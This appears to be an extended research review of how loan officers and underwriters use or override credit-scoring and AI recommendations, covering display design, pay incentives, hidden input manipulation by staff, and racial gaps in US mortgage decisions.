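| Whether the estimate was above 70% | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been correct 66% of the time, and always following the model 82%. Specialists with the full estimate were 12 percentage points less accurate than the model, so for every 1,000 applications their overrides introduced about 120 more errors than they corrected. They had been told how accurate the model was. Because everyone received the same briefing, the experiment cannot show how much it helped, but it clearly was not enough to bring these specialists up to the model's accuracy.

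The specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. The model had already used the same facts, so in effect they counted those facts twice. Suppose the model puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 55% and a specialist's own impression is 40%. The right decision is to approve, because the impression contains nothing new. A specialist who averages the two gets 47.5% and refuses.

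This also explains why less information led to better decisions. The message "above 50%" covers applicants at 55% as well as those at 95%. If their average is 75%, a specialist who averages that with 40% gets 57.5% and approves. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this calibrated coarsening: replacing a detailed score with a few broad categories whose boundaries are chosen to help biased readers make better decisions. The choice of boundary matters, since messages based on 30% or 70% did no better than the full estimate. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% message than with the full estimate.

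A bank should be careful about copying this display. It worked for people who had no information to add, but an underwriter may have just spoken to the applicant's employer. That underwriter needs to know whether the model's estimate is 55% or 95%, because the same news should reverse the recommendation at 55% but not at 95%. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows mathematically that a well-chosen display can sometimes correct a reader's bias without losing any of the information's value. But this bias is hardest to correct in the decisions where information is most valuable.

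The poor results in this experiment are compatible with those from microlending. The specialists had a short application and no rationale, and Lu and Zhang would expect people to add nothing under those conditions. The match is imperfect, because Wang and colleagues' evaluators did add something with limited information.

### Deciding before seeing the score

Some lenders might require staff to record their own view before seeing the model's recommendation, to encourage independent thinking. All the evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment did this, so the experiment cannot show whether it helps.

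Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's output first. The application came first in nine cases out of ten. Separately, in nine cases out of ten, specialists estimated the chance of repayment both before and after seeing the second piece of information, and otherwise only at the end. Neither change had a systematic effect on their decisions or final estimates. This is the best direct evidence from lending professionals on having staff record a judgment before they see the AI's output, and it gives little support to the practice. But each comparison group had only one case in ten, so the study could have missed a small effect. Giving a private percentage is also a weaker commitment than entering a verdict that a manager can see.

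Banks still have a practical reason to record what staff would decide before seeing the model's recommendation. They can then measure whether the model improves staff decisions, or whether staff improve on the model's.

### Thresholds fitted to each loan officer

The 50% message helped some specialists more than others. Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but men improved almost four times as much with it, because they were more willing to rely on it. Less experienced specialists did worse on their own and gained more from the AI.

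A lender could give each loan officer a different threshold. If an officer heavily discounts the model, a message that the applicant's chance of repayment is above 70% is a stronger endorsement than a message that it is above 50%, and may be enough to change the decision. Dreyfuss and Hoong used the specialists' past decisions to predict which display would suit each of them. Using data from the first experiment, they predicted that assigning displays this way would move about 45% of specialists away from the 50% threshold and raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average.

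The same researchers, Hoong and Dreyfuss, then registered a trial of the idea in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2025). They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan officers, underwriters and processors. The first stage would show how each one responded to different displays. In the second, half would receive a personalised threshold, a quarter the standard one, and a quarter a display that had performed best or second best across the group in the first stage. The last comparison is demanding because it tests whether personalisation beats finding out what works for most people.

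The trial was due to end on June 14, 2025. Its registry entry, last updated two weeks earlier, lists it as ongoing and gives no results. The July 8, 2025 version of *Calibrated Coarsening* still presents the gain from personalisation as a prediction. There is no experimental evidence yet that personalised thresholds improve lending decisions. The effect may also be hard to detect, because the predicted gain of 2.5 points is not much larger than the first experiment's standard error of 1.7 points.

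### Prompts for microloan evaluators

Two further field experiments in microlending, both under review at journals, tested prompts that resemble short training. Lu's research page summarises both papers, which Lu wrote with Ware, Raghu and Shao. In one experiment, a prompt told evaluators that they, not the AI, were the primary authority. These evaluators processed information more deeply, used the AI's recommendations with more discernment and felt more responsible for the outcome. The researchers report that decisions did not get worse, but not that they improved. A bank could easily mistake this change for better lending, because staff who feel responsible and read files closely look like good reviewers.

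The other experiment asked evaluators to consider the borrower's circumstances from the borrower's perspective. They deliberated more carefully and, in this case, made more accurate decisions. If the result holds up, it may be because this prompt directed evaluators' attention to the file, whereas the message about authority directed it to their own role.

Staff may also need warning about changes in how applications are written. Lu, Dhillon, Gao and Zhang had 59 professional evaluators assess 1,000 microloan applications, and varied the share that applicants had written with the help of a language model. When the share was 15% to 30%, more qualified borrowers got loans and defaults did not rise. When it was 60% to 75%, the applications read so much alike that evaluators found them less informative, put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve loans, and their decisions got worse.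 In the researchers' mathematical model, evaluators can do even worse when they are unsure how common such help is. This is a reason to warn staff, though the experiment did not test a warning.

### Evidence from outside lending

Tests on other groups suggest ways to train bank staff, but cannot show that these would work in a bank. One of the simplest is telling people which inputs the algorithm uses. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, this made participants in the demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues less likely to average their own prediction with the algorithm's whatever they knew. An underwriter with such a list could tell which facts in a file the model had not used. Unlike a rationale, the list is the same for every applicant, so a bank could teach it in an afternoon.

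The same overview describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) in which managers chose whether to leave hiring decisions to an algorithm. After the managers received feedback on their own hiring performance, the share who delegated rose from 34% to 50%. Feedback therefore reduced overconfidence, but the managers were deciding whether to hand over the whole task. A loan officer decides which individual recommendations to reject, and a general loss of confidence could stop the officer from making good overrides as well as bad ones.

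*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) also found overconfidence, in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that an earlier version of this work found no benefit from replacing detailed scores with broad categories. The online workers and the loan specialists responded differently to much the same treatment, so results from one group may not apply to the other.

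In an experiment described in the special-issue overview, Krakowski and colleagues (2025) adjusted the training, work procedures, authority and incentives of a pharmaceutical company's sales staff to fit how each person thought. Staff did better with AI when the package suited them, and without tailoring the AI could leave them worse off than before. Because the training was combined with the other changes, its separate effect is unknown.

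Dreyfuss and Hoong reviewed research on general training against biased reasoning and concluded that most studies find little effect unless the training is very extensive, such as a course in statistics. They also concluded that any benefits tend to stay within the subject taught. For a bank, this favours practice on real loan files over a general seminar on automation bias.

None of these studies compared such practice, or a course on a particular model's typical errors, with ordinary working conditions for lending staff. Loan officers learn slowly from normal work because they may wait months or years to find out whether a borrower repays. A bank could shorten the wait by having staff judge old applications alongside the model's recommendations, then immediately showing them whether each borrower repaid. Because the bank sees repayment only on loans it approved, trainees would get the least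 practice with the kinds of applicants it usually refuses, unless it had approved some loans at random, as Monedo did.

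## How pay, targets and workload change loan officers' overrides

Training can improve a loan officer's judgment, but pay and targets affect whether the officer acts on it. An officer who earns a bonus for every approval may recognise a bad risk and approve the loan anyway. Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from a lender that already relies on AI. They studied the Chinese small-business lender where soft information made officers' changes more profitable.

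### A lender that brought back its loan officers

At the company, a licensed lender in Zhejiang province, loan officers made credit decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Because a regulatory cap on interest rates made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover their expected defaults, the system refused so many of them that the company struggled to grow. In mid-2023, the company put newly hired loan officers in charge of final decisions.

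The AI system still assesses every application, using over 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal and, in both cases, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the "customer officer", the employee who brought in the application and helped complete it. The loan officer can change any part of the recommendation.

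Officers used this freedom often. Of the 18,490 loans in the study, all approved in 2024, 61% were low-side overrides. The data leave out every application that officers turned down, so 61% is not the share of the AI's refusals that officers overturned. Officers also offered more generous terms than the AI recommended.

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
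| Annual interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

### Comparing the officer's profit with the AI's

The company knows what it earned on the officers' terms but has to guess what it would have earned on the AI's. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a credit limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower borrowed ¥100,000, and the company made ¥5,933 after adjusting for the timing of the repayments.

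The AI's limit was half the officer's, so the researchers assume the borrower would have taken half as much, ¥50,000, under the AI's terms. They also halve the principal repayments and recalculate the interest at the AI's higher rate, which gives a profit of ¥3,491. They credit the officer with the difference, ¥2,442, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

In this example, whether the officer's or the AI's decision earns the company more depends on how much the borrower is assumed to borrow. The borrower wanted ¥100,000, which the AI's limit would also have allowed. If the borrower had taken the full amount on the AI's terms, the company would have made about ¥6,982, and the officer's result would have been worse than the AI's by about 1% of the loan instead of better by 2.4%.

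The average result is just as fragile, because it depends on an assumed interest rate. In the December 2025 version of the paper, officers earned less than the AI would have by an average of 0.5% of the loan, with a median difference near zero, and they did better than the AI on 52% of loans. In the results that Chen and colleagues presented in May 2026, officers were ahead by 0.2% on average and did better on 57% of loans. The loans and the company's actual profits were the same, but the researchers had changed the interest rate they assumed for applications the AI wanted to refuse. They first used the rate the AI suggested, which was often so high that borrowers might not have accepted it. They then used the average rate on the previous month's loans, reasoning that the company would have lent the money to someone else.

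The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024. Before pay, that officer added about ¥830,000 to the company's profit on the later figures, but lost the company about ¥180,000 on the earlier ones. The safest reading is that officers and the AI did about equally well on loan terms.

The comparison is less informative about the decision to override a refusal. Suppose the AI recommends refusal but suggests a limit of ¥100,000. The officer approves ¥200,000, and the borrower takes it all and repays half. The company loses ¥100,000, which a refusal would have prevented. The researchers' method assumes that the AI would have lent ¥100,000 and lost ¥50,000, so it attributes only half the loss to the officer. The method also undercounts the officer's contribution when an applicant the AI would have refused proves creditworthy. Low-side override loans earned less than loans that both the AI and the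 officer approved, but that does not show whether the company should have made the override loans.

### Which overrides did better and worse

The researchers then compared loans by the same officer, controlling for the month and the borrower's industry, to see when officers did better or worse relative to the AI. They drew soft information from the comments officers wrote to justify their decisions. One officer noted that a client had a pending court case but was the plaintiff, which a model that only counts lawsuits would miss.

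The table shows how much each factor changed the officer's result, in percentage points of the amount borrowed, when the researchers considered all the factors together. For the last column, they checked the results by assuming that borrowers would have taken the same amount on the AI's terms, up to the AI's limit.

| Factor | Main estimate | If borrowers took the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Long comment by the officer | +0.29 | +0.17 (no clear effect) |
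| Comment on family support | +0.36 | +0.13 (no clear effect) |
| Comment explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.17 | −0.89 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.56 | −0.41 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.64 | −0.41 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.44 | −0.57 |
| Approval at a peak hour | −0.24 | −0.10 (no clear effect) |
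| Approval around a national holiday | −0.34 | −0.02 (no clear effect) |

The last column matters because differences in loan size drive most of the main results. A bigger loan usually makes more money if it is repaid, so the main method tends to score officers higher when they lend more and lower when they cut a loan out of caution. Without that effect, the evidence for soft information is much weaker and the evidence for fatigue disappears, but the harm from personal ties and from falling behind colleagues remains.

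The company pays larger bonuses to officers who approve more loans, and a large screen in their meeting room shows everyone's progress in real time. Chen and colleagues counted officers as behind if they had approved fewer loans so far that day than the average for the same hours of the previous week. When officers were behind, results on a ¥100,000 loan were about ¥640 worse, three times the officers' average advantage over the AI. Falling behind may not have caused all of this difference, since a difficult set of files can itself make an officer fall behind.

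The evidence on Friday deadlines is weaker. In the December version, loans approved between 4 and 5 p.m. on Fridays did 0.63 points worse, but the effect was no longer clear once the researchers controlled for other factors, and the May results omit it. The May results also replace the half hour before the company's free dinner, when officers had seemed to do slightly worse, with national holidays.

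The evidence on workload is limited in other ways. One of the two daily peaks runs from 10 to 11 a.m., starting two hours after work begins, so a full queue is a more likely cause than exhaustion. A full queue is also a different problem from the loss of attention that can set in when a model is almost always right.

Complexity has a larger effect, but the reason is uncertain. Officers did worst relative to the AI with borrowers who had loans elsewhere. In December the researchers attributed this to the difficulty of such cases, but by May they treated the same measure as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the AI should have an advantage there. The data do not show which explanation is right. In the December version, officers also did 0.68 points worse in industries where they had approved fewer than ten loans in the previous month, which fits the difficulty explanation better.

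Officers' extra knowledge seems to help most, and their favouritism to do most harm, when they approve a loan the AI recommended refusing. In the December version, a shared home province was associated with a result 1.62 points worse on these loans, while explaining a lawsuit improved the result by 1.07 points. Neither had a clear effect when the AI had also recommended approval.

A lender might curb that favouritism by changing how it uses the AI's output. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, which studied a Chinese lender that makes car-backed loans, an advisory score alone made no discernible difference to the gap between local and non-local borrowers, but the gap shrank once the algorithm decided by default.

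### What changed when defaults counted

On July 1, 2024, the Zhejiang lender began to evaluate officers formally, based half on the number of loans they approved and half on the default rate of the loans they had approved over the previous 12 months. Until then, it had paid them a salary and a bonus without explicitly counting defaults.

| Factor | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
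| Comment on family support | +0.20 (no clear effect) | +0.79 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 (no clear effect) |
| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 (no clear effect) |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Approval at a peak hour | 0.00 | −0.60 |

An officer who will be held responsible for a default has a reason to stop doing favours and to find out whether a borrower's son will really help with the payments. That takes more thought, which may be why busy hours and difficult borrowers became more of a problem. The new rule did not relieve the pressure to keep up with colleagues, because half of the evaluation still depended on volume, and officers saw each day's approvals on the screen months before any defaults on those loans appeared.

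However, the rule applied to every officer at once, so anything else that changed in mid-2024 could have contributed. The researchers also excluded loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year. The sample included 11,374 loans from the first half and 7,113 from the second. The figures show how the effect of each factor changed, but they do not establish that officers did better overall.

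### How far to trust the comparison

Liu, whose study of officers at another Chinese lender appears earlier, raised two further objections in a discussion of Chen and colleagues. Liu was more troubled by their assumption that a borrower would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms. If an officer doubles a loan and the larger debt pushes the borrower into default, the method assumes that the smaller loan would have defaulted too. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on loans that did not default and found similar results. That check cannot resolve the objection, because it excludes the loans that may have defaulted because an officer increased them.

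Liu's other objection is that the data contain only approved loans. Officers who hear something discouraging in the meeting may refuse the applicant, so the remaining comments are mostly favourable and probably make soft information look too valuable. The missing refusals may also hide some of the harm from personal ties and targets. Liu suggested the company count how often officers refused applicants the AI would have approved. If this happened in fewer than 5% of cases, it would matter little, but at 20% to 30% the results would need much stronger caveats.

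An experiment would avoid many of these problems, and researchers have run several on officers' pay, though in settings without an AI recommendation.

### Paying for volume and paying for repayment

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) paid loan officers in India to review actual loan applications under three kinds of pay scheme. Some schemes rewarded officers for approving loans, some rewarded them only if the loans performed, and some also penalised them for defaults. The officers made 14,675 decisions.

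A hypothetical example shows why the penalty matters. The lender described earlier makes $1,000 on a sound loan and loses $5,000 on a default, so it should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. Its loan officer earns nothing for refusing an applicant.

| Officer's pay | Expected pay at 10% chance of default | Expected pay at 30% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per approval | $50 | $50 |
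| $50 if the loan is repaid | $45 | $35 |
| $50 if repaid, minus $250 if not | $20 | −$40 |
| *Lender's expected profit* | *$400* | *−$800* |

The lender loses money on the applicant with a 30% chance of default, but an officer on either of the first two schemes still gains by approving the loan. A bonus that depends on repayment gives the officer a reason to prefer safe applicants when there is time to handle only some of them, but no reason to turn anyone away. Only the penalty makes the officer break even at the same default risk as the lender.

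In the experiment, officers who stood to lose money from defaults screened applications more carefully and lent more conservatively, though this had only a moderate effect on the loans' profitability. A penalty can also be too severe. If the officer in the example lost $500 for each default, they would earn more on average by refusing anyone with more than a one-in-eleven chance of default, including many applicants the lender would want. Those refusals would be high-side overrides, and the lender would never see their cost. Evaluating officers by their default rate penalizes them for wrong approvals but not for wrong refusals.

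Volume pay also affected how officers rated applicants. Officers with strong incentives to approve loans gave internal ratings up to 0.3 standard deviations too favourable, enough to move an average applicant past about 12% of the others. Cole and colleagues describe this as a change in how officers perceived risk. If so, officers believed some of the inflated ratings they gave, and a bank that looks only for deliberate cheating will miss those.

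Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) found that when a bank moved loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay, the officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. About one loan in ten probably lost money. The officers' recommendations carried more weight in the bank's decisions but contained no more information. Loans made at the end of the month were more likely to default, which lends some support to the doubtful Friday effect at the Chinese lender. The officers raised their ratings most for applicants with a middling chance of approval, where the rating could change the decision. A bank would normally place these applicants in the review band.

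### Overrides hidden in the model's inputs

One response to such behaviour is to remove the officer's discretion and let a model decide from hard information. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications at a European bank that had done this. The bank's model calculated each rating from hard information alone, but loan officers entered that information and earned more when they made more loans.

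Suppose an officer enters an applicant's income, debts and monthly expenses, and the rating falls just short of the cut-off. The officer lowers the expenses by $200 and tries again, and on the third attempt the application passes. The bank's records then show that the officer followed the model's recommendation to approve. They show no override, although the officer has in effect approved someone the model rejected.

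An earlier paper from the same project, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, describes how the researchers detected this. They compared applicants who narrowly failed the cut-off with those who narrowly passed. The two groups are almost equally creditworthy, so honest mistakes should be about equally common in both. But officers made extra attempts to get the failing applications through. These attempts also changed when the bank moved the cut-off, which is hard to explain if officers were only correcting honest mistakes.

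Some extra attempts must have been legitimate, for instance when an applicant found a missing payslip. But Berg and colleagues also found that loans with more attempts were more likely to default. If officers had mostly been correcting errors, the final rating should have been more accurate and the number of attempts should not have predicted default.

Hidden overrides do more lasting damage than open ones because the bank loses both the original recommendation and the true inputs. After an open override, it still has the recommendation and can compare it with the outcome. If the bank later trains a new model on records with hidden overrides, the model will learn from applicants whose expenses were falsely recorded as low, and will underrate the value of actually having low expenses.

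### A second person without a sales target

Banks often ask someone outside the sales team to check the loan officer's work. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied small-business lending in which separate credit officers had to approve the ratings. Knowing that credit officers would check, loan officers inflated the ratings they proposed. The credit officers expected this and partly reversed the inflation. More experienced loan officers were selective about which parts of a rating they inflated.

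Such a check can lead loan officers to routinely inflate ratings and credit officers to discount them. If the credit officer assumes every rating is a little too high and marks it down, a loan officer who reports honestly puts the client at a disadvantage. The same could happen with a model's score if reviewers come to believe that colleagues have altered the inputs to improve it.

Independent approval can still reduce defaults substantially. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied 75,000 home loan applications at a bank that required a risk manager's approval for applicants who looked risky based on hard information. Berg compared applicants just above and below the threshold for this requirement, and before and after the bank moved it, and found that involving risk managers cut the default rate by more than half. This result applies to applicants near the threshold. The risk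 managers may also have rejected many sound borrowers because, like officers penalized for defaults, they may have little to lose by refusing.

### When a committee expects a score

A model can also change how hard people work, even if their pay stays the same. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Its loan officers visited applicants and sometimes estimated a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decided on the loan.

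Committees could avoid a decision by passing the application to a regional manager or sending the officer out for more information. Referring it to the manager took up the time of someone the bank paid at least four times as much as a loan officer. But it did not reduce the committee members' bonuses, which depended on the branch's loans no matter who had approved them.

The bank introduced a credit score calculated from facts already in the application file. Over four months in eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned each of 1,421 applications to one of three groups when it reached the committee. The committee saw no score for the first group and saw the score at the outset for the second. For the third, it made a provisional decision first, knowing that the score would follow.

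Committees failed to decide on 11% of applications when they had no score, and having one lowered that rate by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%. Committees with a score also spent 16% longer on each application, an extra 46 seconds on top of 4.7 minutes, with the increase concentrated in the cases that took longest.

In the third group, committees still waiting for the score were already 3.9 percentage points more likely to reach a decision than committees that would never see one. The difference grew to 5.2 points after they saw it. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came before they saw the score, and they almost never changed a provisional decision afterwards.

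Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score gave committee members a reason to use what they already knew. Bonuses did not depend on the score, so pay cannot explain this. Members may have worried about looking careless compared with the score, or felt safer making a decision that a score could later help to justify. They may also have found a provisional decision easier to make than a final one, because it did not bind the committee. But they later changed few of these decisions, which suggests that they took them seriously.

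The effects on loan quality are less certain. The experiment found no clear difference in defaults between the groups, but committees seem to have learned to guess the scores, and by the third month they were deciding as often without a score as with one. The researchers therefore also compared the eight branches with similar ones elsewhere. Defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower in the branches with scores, from a base of about 9.5%, and the return on loans was 1.5 points higher, but both results are statistically weak.

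Asking staff to decide before they see the algorithm's answer may work better when colleagues will see both answers. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study gained little from recording an estimate first, but they worked alone on hypothetical loans. A BancaMia committee made its decision in front of a branch manager who was about to see the score too.

### Where the pressure goes

BancaMia's officers also had volume bonuses and supplied the facts behind the score, yet the researchers found no sign that the score became worse at predicting default during the trial. One likely reason is that BancaMia's score only informed the committee, while the rating at the European bank decided whether a loan could go ahead. Officers gain more from adjusting a model's inputs when its output has more influence on the decision. The four-month trial may also have been too short for officers to learn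 how to adjust the inputs.

The type of incentive therefore affects the direction of overrides, and the rules about discretion affect whether the bank can see them. Volume pay encourages low-side overrides. If the bank allows these, it can record them and eventually compare them with repayments. If it forbids them but keeps the volume bonus, officers can change the model's inputs to get the same approvals, and the recorded override rate falls while lending gets worse. Penalties for default or fear of legal blame encourage high-side overrides. Officers can hide these too, by entering a low estimate of income so that the model recommends refusal. None of the studies reviewed here looked for this, and it would be harder to detect because refused applicants have no repayment records.

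The Chinese lender may also have hidden overrides. Customer officers, whose job is to bring in business, help gather the information that goes into the AI system, and loan officers are supposed to judge its reliability. This is harder when the customer officer works in a remote area, and loan officers did worse on those loans. Some of their apparent poor judgment may be due to unreliable information from customer officers.

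A bank can look for hidden overrides by keeping every version of an application. It can then check whether officers change more figures when an application narrowly fails, whether the changes nearly always help the applicant, and whether the resulting loans default more often than others with the same final score. A low override rate is reassuring only if the checks find none of these patterns.

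## US mortgage and car-loan underwriters

Lenders seldom publish what their models recommended, so outsiders can rarely count overrides. American mortgages are an exception because, since 2018, all but the smallest lenders have had to report to the federal government both their decision and the recommendation of any automated underwriting system they used. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used these records to study nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019.

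### How automated underwriting works

Most American mortgages are backed by a government-related program. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, buy loans from lenders. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans, mainly to people with small down payments and lower credit scores. The lender makes the loan, but the program bears most of the risk that the borrower will default.

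Lenders enter an application into an automated underwriting system to learn whether a loan program will accept it. Bhutta and colleagues report that Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter handled 63% of applications for standard 30-year loans, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor 14% and the FHA's TOTAL scorecard 11%.

Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the factors that Desktop Underwriter weighs. Some come from the credit report, such as missed payments, credit card use and recent requests for credit. Others come from the application, such as the down payment, savings, type of property and debts relative to income. Fannie Mae does not publish the formula. The other two systems consider similar factors, and none of the three may use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. Each system estimates the risk of default, checks the loan against the program's rules, such as its maximum loan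 size, and recommends only loans that pass both tests.

The lender's underwriter makes the final decision and can overrule the system's recommendation, which is based only on the information someone typed in. The underwriter may later find that the applicant's employer will not confirm the salary, or that an appraiser values the house at less than expected. The underwriter may also accept a good explanation for a problem that the system counted against the applicant.

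Fannie Mae limits this second kind of override. According to its *Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), a loan that Desktop Underwriter rates "Refer with Caution" is too risky for Fannie Mae to accept on the system's assessment. The *Selling Guide* lets the lender underwrite the loan manually if the credit report contained serious errors or if extenuating circumstances explain a bad record. The loan must then meet the manual underwriting standards, which means more work for the lender.

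Lenders also impose stricter standards of their own, known as overlays. A lender might require a credit score of 640 where the system would accept 620. The FDIC's term for a refusal under such a rule is a policy override. A lender that bears little of the default risk may still want overlays because, as Bhutta and colleagues note, it could face a lawsuit or have to take back a loan it underwrote badly (a "putback").

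### How often lenders overrode the systems

Lenders refused 10% of the applications, the systems would have refused 6%, and the two disagreed on 9%. High-side overrides, in which the lender refused an application the system would have approved, therefore outnumbered low-side overrides, in which the lender approved one the system would have refused, by 4% of all applications. Since the two add up to 9%, high-side overrides made up about 6.5% of all applications and low-side overrides about 2.5%. The same calculation works for each group of applicants.

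| Applicants | System would refuse | Lender refused | High-side overrides | Low-side overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 10% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| White | 5% | 8% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Black | 14% | 18% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Asian | 5% | 10% | 6.5% | 1.5% |

The published figures are rounded to whole percentages, so the last two columns could be off by up to three-quarters of a point. The appendix to Bhutta and colleagues' 2024 working paper confirms the totals. Lenders refused about 7% of the applications that the systems accepted (about 578,000) and approved about 40% of those that the systems rejected (about 227,000). Lenders were much more likely to overturn a system's rejection than its acceptance, but the systems accepted so many applications that most overrides were still high-side (refusals of accepted applications).

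Like any override rate, these counts include overrides made for different reasons. The high-side figure combines overlays and personal judgments with corrections, such as when an employer reports a lower salary than the applicant did. The reasons lenders give for refusals only partly distinguish these cases.

### Biased overrides or unseen risks

Treating applicants differently because of race is illegal in the United States, whether staff override an approval or a refusal. To look for such treatment, Bhutta and colleagues compared refusal rates in three ways. The table shows how many percentage points higher each group's refusal rate was than that of White applicants.

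| Applicants | All applications | Same system recommendation | Same recommendation and similar recorded facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Hispanic | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asian | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The recorded facts in the last column include credit score, income, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to home value. The comparison also accounts for the lender, county and month. Munnell and colleagues had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants in Boston, using similarly detailed files from the early 1990s.

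The remaining 2 percentage points could come from biased overrides. Lenders refused Black applicants more often than similar White applicants, by 1.8 points among applications the systems had accepted and by 3 points among those they had rejected.

The gap could also come from risk factors missing from the researchers' data, such as savings or time in the present job. The systems cannot use race, yet they rejected Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than White applicants with similar recorded facts, so the two groups must differ in ways the data don't capture.

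However, the 2-point gap already compares applicants with the same system recommendation. Unseen factors can explain it only if lenders treat those factors differently than the systems do. For example, a system might accept applicants with two months' savings, while a lender's overlay requires four. If a smaller share of accepted Black applicants than of other accepted applicants have four months' savings, the lender will refuse Black applicants more often even if it ignores race.

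Bhutta and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was. They defined strictness as how much more often a lender refused White applicants than other lenders did, given the same recorded facts. Leaving out minority applicants kept any bias against them from affecting the measure. If overlays caused the gap, stricter lenders should have larger gaps, and they did. The correlation between strictness and the gap was 0.63 for Black applicants, 0.50 for Hispanic applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The Black–White gap was 0.7 points at the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third.

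Stricter lenders did not seem to attract riskier applicants. Their applicants looked slightly safer on paper, and the automated systems, which work the same way for every lender, detected no extra hidden risk. In a smaller sample of 48 lenders, borrowers from stricter lenders fell behind on payments less often, even after the researchers accounted for recorded facts. Overlays therefore seem to screen out some risk, though the records cannot show how many sound borrowers they turn away.

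The strictness test does not rule out biased overrides, which could produce the same pattern. If staff everywhere were twice as likely to find fault with a Black applicant's file as with a similar White applicant's, a lenient lender that refused 1% of White applicants would refuse 2% of similar Black applicants, a gap of 1 percentage point. A strict lender that refused 6% of White applicants would refuse 12% of similar Black applicants, a gap of 6 points. The small gap at lenient lenders does count against a bias that raises Black applicants' refusal rate by the same number of points at every lender.

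Unseen risk is also a weaker explanation for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The systems' assessments showed almost no hidden difference between them and White applicants, yet lenders still refused them more often. Lenders often blamed incomplete applications or unverifiable information for these extra refusals. Those reasons may be genuine and still reflect unequal treatment, because an applicant's paperwork depends partly on the loan officer's help. In a national survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. If a loan officer chases a missing payslip for one applicant but not for another, an underwriter who judges both files by the same standard will refuse the second, and an audit of overrides alone would miss the cause.

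Bhutta and colleagues conclude only that unseen factors explain at least part of the gap, so the gap of 1 to 2 points overstates the role of unequal treatment. Bartlett and colleagues had earlier blamed loan officers more directly. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, they found that lenders who met applicants in person refused minorities about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues reply that these estimates did not account for credit scores. In Bhutta's data, the Black–White gap was 1.9 points larger at lenders that automated more of the process.

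### A gap that closes by the end of the month

Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, give more weight to what lending staff do. They studied applications from 2018 to 2022, accounting for the systems' recommendations and for recorded risk factors. In the first week of the month, lenders approved Black applicants 2.4 percentage points less often than similar White applicants. By the last week, the gap had fallen to about zero.

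The mix of applicants hardly changed during the month, so differences in risk should not have disappeared within weeks. Giacoletti and colleagues point instead to loan officers' monthly quotas. About half of all loans closed in the last week of the month, when officers were running out of time to meet them. The gap narrowed by up to 1 point more for officers who had made fewer loans than most of their colleagues the month before. Officers do not make the final decision, but they can help an applicant correct an error or find a document. Knowing which officer handled an application improved predictions of the outcome about twice as much as knowing the lender.

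An earlier version, *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, attributed at least half of the observed gap to loan officers' subjective judgment. The 2026 paper that replaced it emphasises deadlines and officers' effort on difficult files. Its estimate of the gap is close to that of Bhutta and colleagues, so the main disagreement is now about the cause.

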